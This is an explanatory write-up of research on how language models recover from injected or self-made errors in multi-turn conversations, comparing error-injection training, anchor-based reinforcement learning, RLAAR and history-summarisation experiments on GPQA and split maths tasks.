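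Gemma may have learned to avoid the injected option rather than to ignore errors in general. After the training, it scored 34% on GPQA with three wrong answers in the transcript but only 14% with none, and the wrong answers can't have taught it any science. A model that avoided the injected option and guessed among the other three would score 33%. The 14% score is worse than guessing, which suggests that many of Gemma's answers were unreadable, so the earlier exchanges may also have helped by showing it how to format its reply. Testing the trained model with right answers in the transcript would help to separate these explanations, because its accuracy should fall sharply if it had learned to avoid whatever answer it saw.

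### Ignoring an error and correcting it

Training with errors did much less to help models recover from their own mistakes. Nam and colleagues let the trained models answer a question up to three times, with their previous answers in the transcript and no feedback from the user. On GPQA, the Qwen models trained with errors finished only one point ahead of those with ordinary training, or two questions out of 198. On a test of social reasoning, the lead was between zero and two points for all three models.

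Gemma was again the exception, finishing eight points ahead on GPQA. No model's score fell between attempts, which suggests that a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. If so, a model that had learned to pick a different option each time would score well.

A model that ignores an error performs as well as it would without the error. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy problems and a 10% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones, so it solves 50 of the 100 on average. If an experimenter adds a wrong answer to every problem and the model ignores them all, it still solves 50 on average, so it is perfectly robust to the added errors. To correct its own error, however, a model usually has to solve a problem it has just failed to solve.

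If the model makes its own mistakes instead, it fails five easy problems and 45 hard ones on average. If it then ignores its wrong answers and tries these 50 again, it will solve an average of 4.5 easy ones and 4.5 hard ones. The other 41 will remain uncorrected even though its earlier errors had no effect on its new answers.

Nam and colleagues also point out that a model's own errors may mislead it more than injected ones. The injected answers were random, whereas a model's own mistake is an answer it was already likely to give. SCoRe's results support the more general point that training on one set of errors may not carry over to another.

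### Using the whole task as an anchor

Chen and colleagues, in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained models on split or corrected maths problems, with the models' own earlier responses in the transcript. They kept only the conversations in which the model did worse than when it received the whole task in one message.

During training, the model read the full conversation and wrote a final answer. It earned a reward if the answer was right, plus a smaller one, the anchor, for writing what the original model would have been likely to write if it had seen the whole task at once:

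anchor = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the original model, given the whole task in one message, assigns to token t. An answer that keeps using a price the user has since corrected will usually score low, because the single message contains only the new price. The anchor carries so little weight that a wrong answer can't earn more than a right one.

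The table shows average accuracy on three sets of split tasks, two in maths and one in coding:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on right answers | Reward for right answers | Reward plus anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.9% | 42.7% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0% | 58.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2% | 69.3% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.8% |

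Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and raised accuracy by 7.5 to 11.9 points. The anchor added another 1.7 to 5.3 points. But it worked about as well without the reward for right answers, so developers could use it on tasks that have no answer key.

A developer can also train a model to make fewer premature errors. RLAAR, a method from 2025, rewards a model for waiting to answer until the user has given enough information. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on four kinds of split task. On average, Qwen2.5 7B achieved 55% of its single-message score before training, 76% after RLAAR and 74% after anchor training. Waiting doesn't help when the first message looks complete but contains a mistake the user corrects later. Anchor training still improved accuracy in such conversations.

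The anchor can't make a model perform better than it does when given the whole task at once, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. Like training with injected errors, the method mainly restores an ability the conversation suppressed.

### Models that ignore too much

A model could pass many of these tests by ignoring its earlier messages. The injected answers in Nam and colleagues' tests were always wrong, and in the anchor training, the user's messages contained everything the model needed. A model that learned from such examples to ignore its own work would fail when a user asked it to extend a program it had written earlier.

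Chen and colleagues found some evidence against this. After the training, a model's final answer stayed close to its previous response in conversations where the original model had ended up right, and moved further from it where the original model had ended up wrong. The trained models also summarised long documents from earlier turns about as well as before, or better. However, the user supplied the documents, so this test doesn't show whether the models would still build on their own earlier work when they had to.

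Earlier replies can also make later answers worse without containing anything false. Şenol compared models that saw only the user's messages with models that also saw their own replies, on 48 maths problems split over several turns. Mistral 7B solved 17 problems without its replies and three with them. When it saw its replies, it tended to say at the last turn that it still needed more information, which had been true only at earlier turns. Training a model to reject false statements wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the model was repeating its earlier behaviour, not a false statement.

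In a second experiment, Şenol tested tasks that depend on everything said so far, such as tracking the stock in several warehouses over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions became no harder. When a separate program replaced the history with a correct record of the current stock, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The record was shorter than the history and contained none of the model's replies, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most. Şenol recommends keeping such records outside the transcript, so the model doesn't have to rely on its last total or recalculate it from the beginning.
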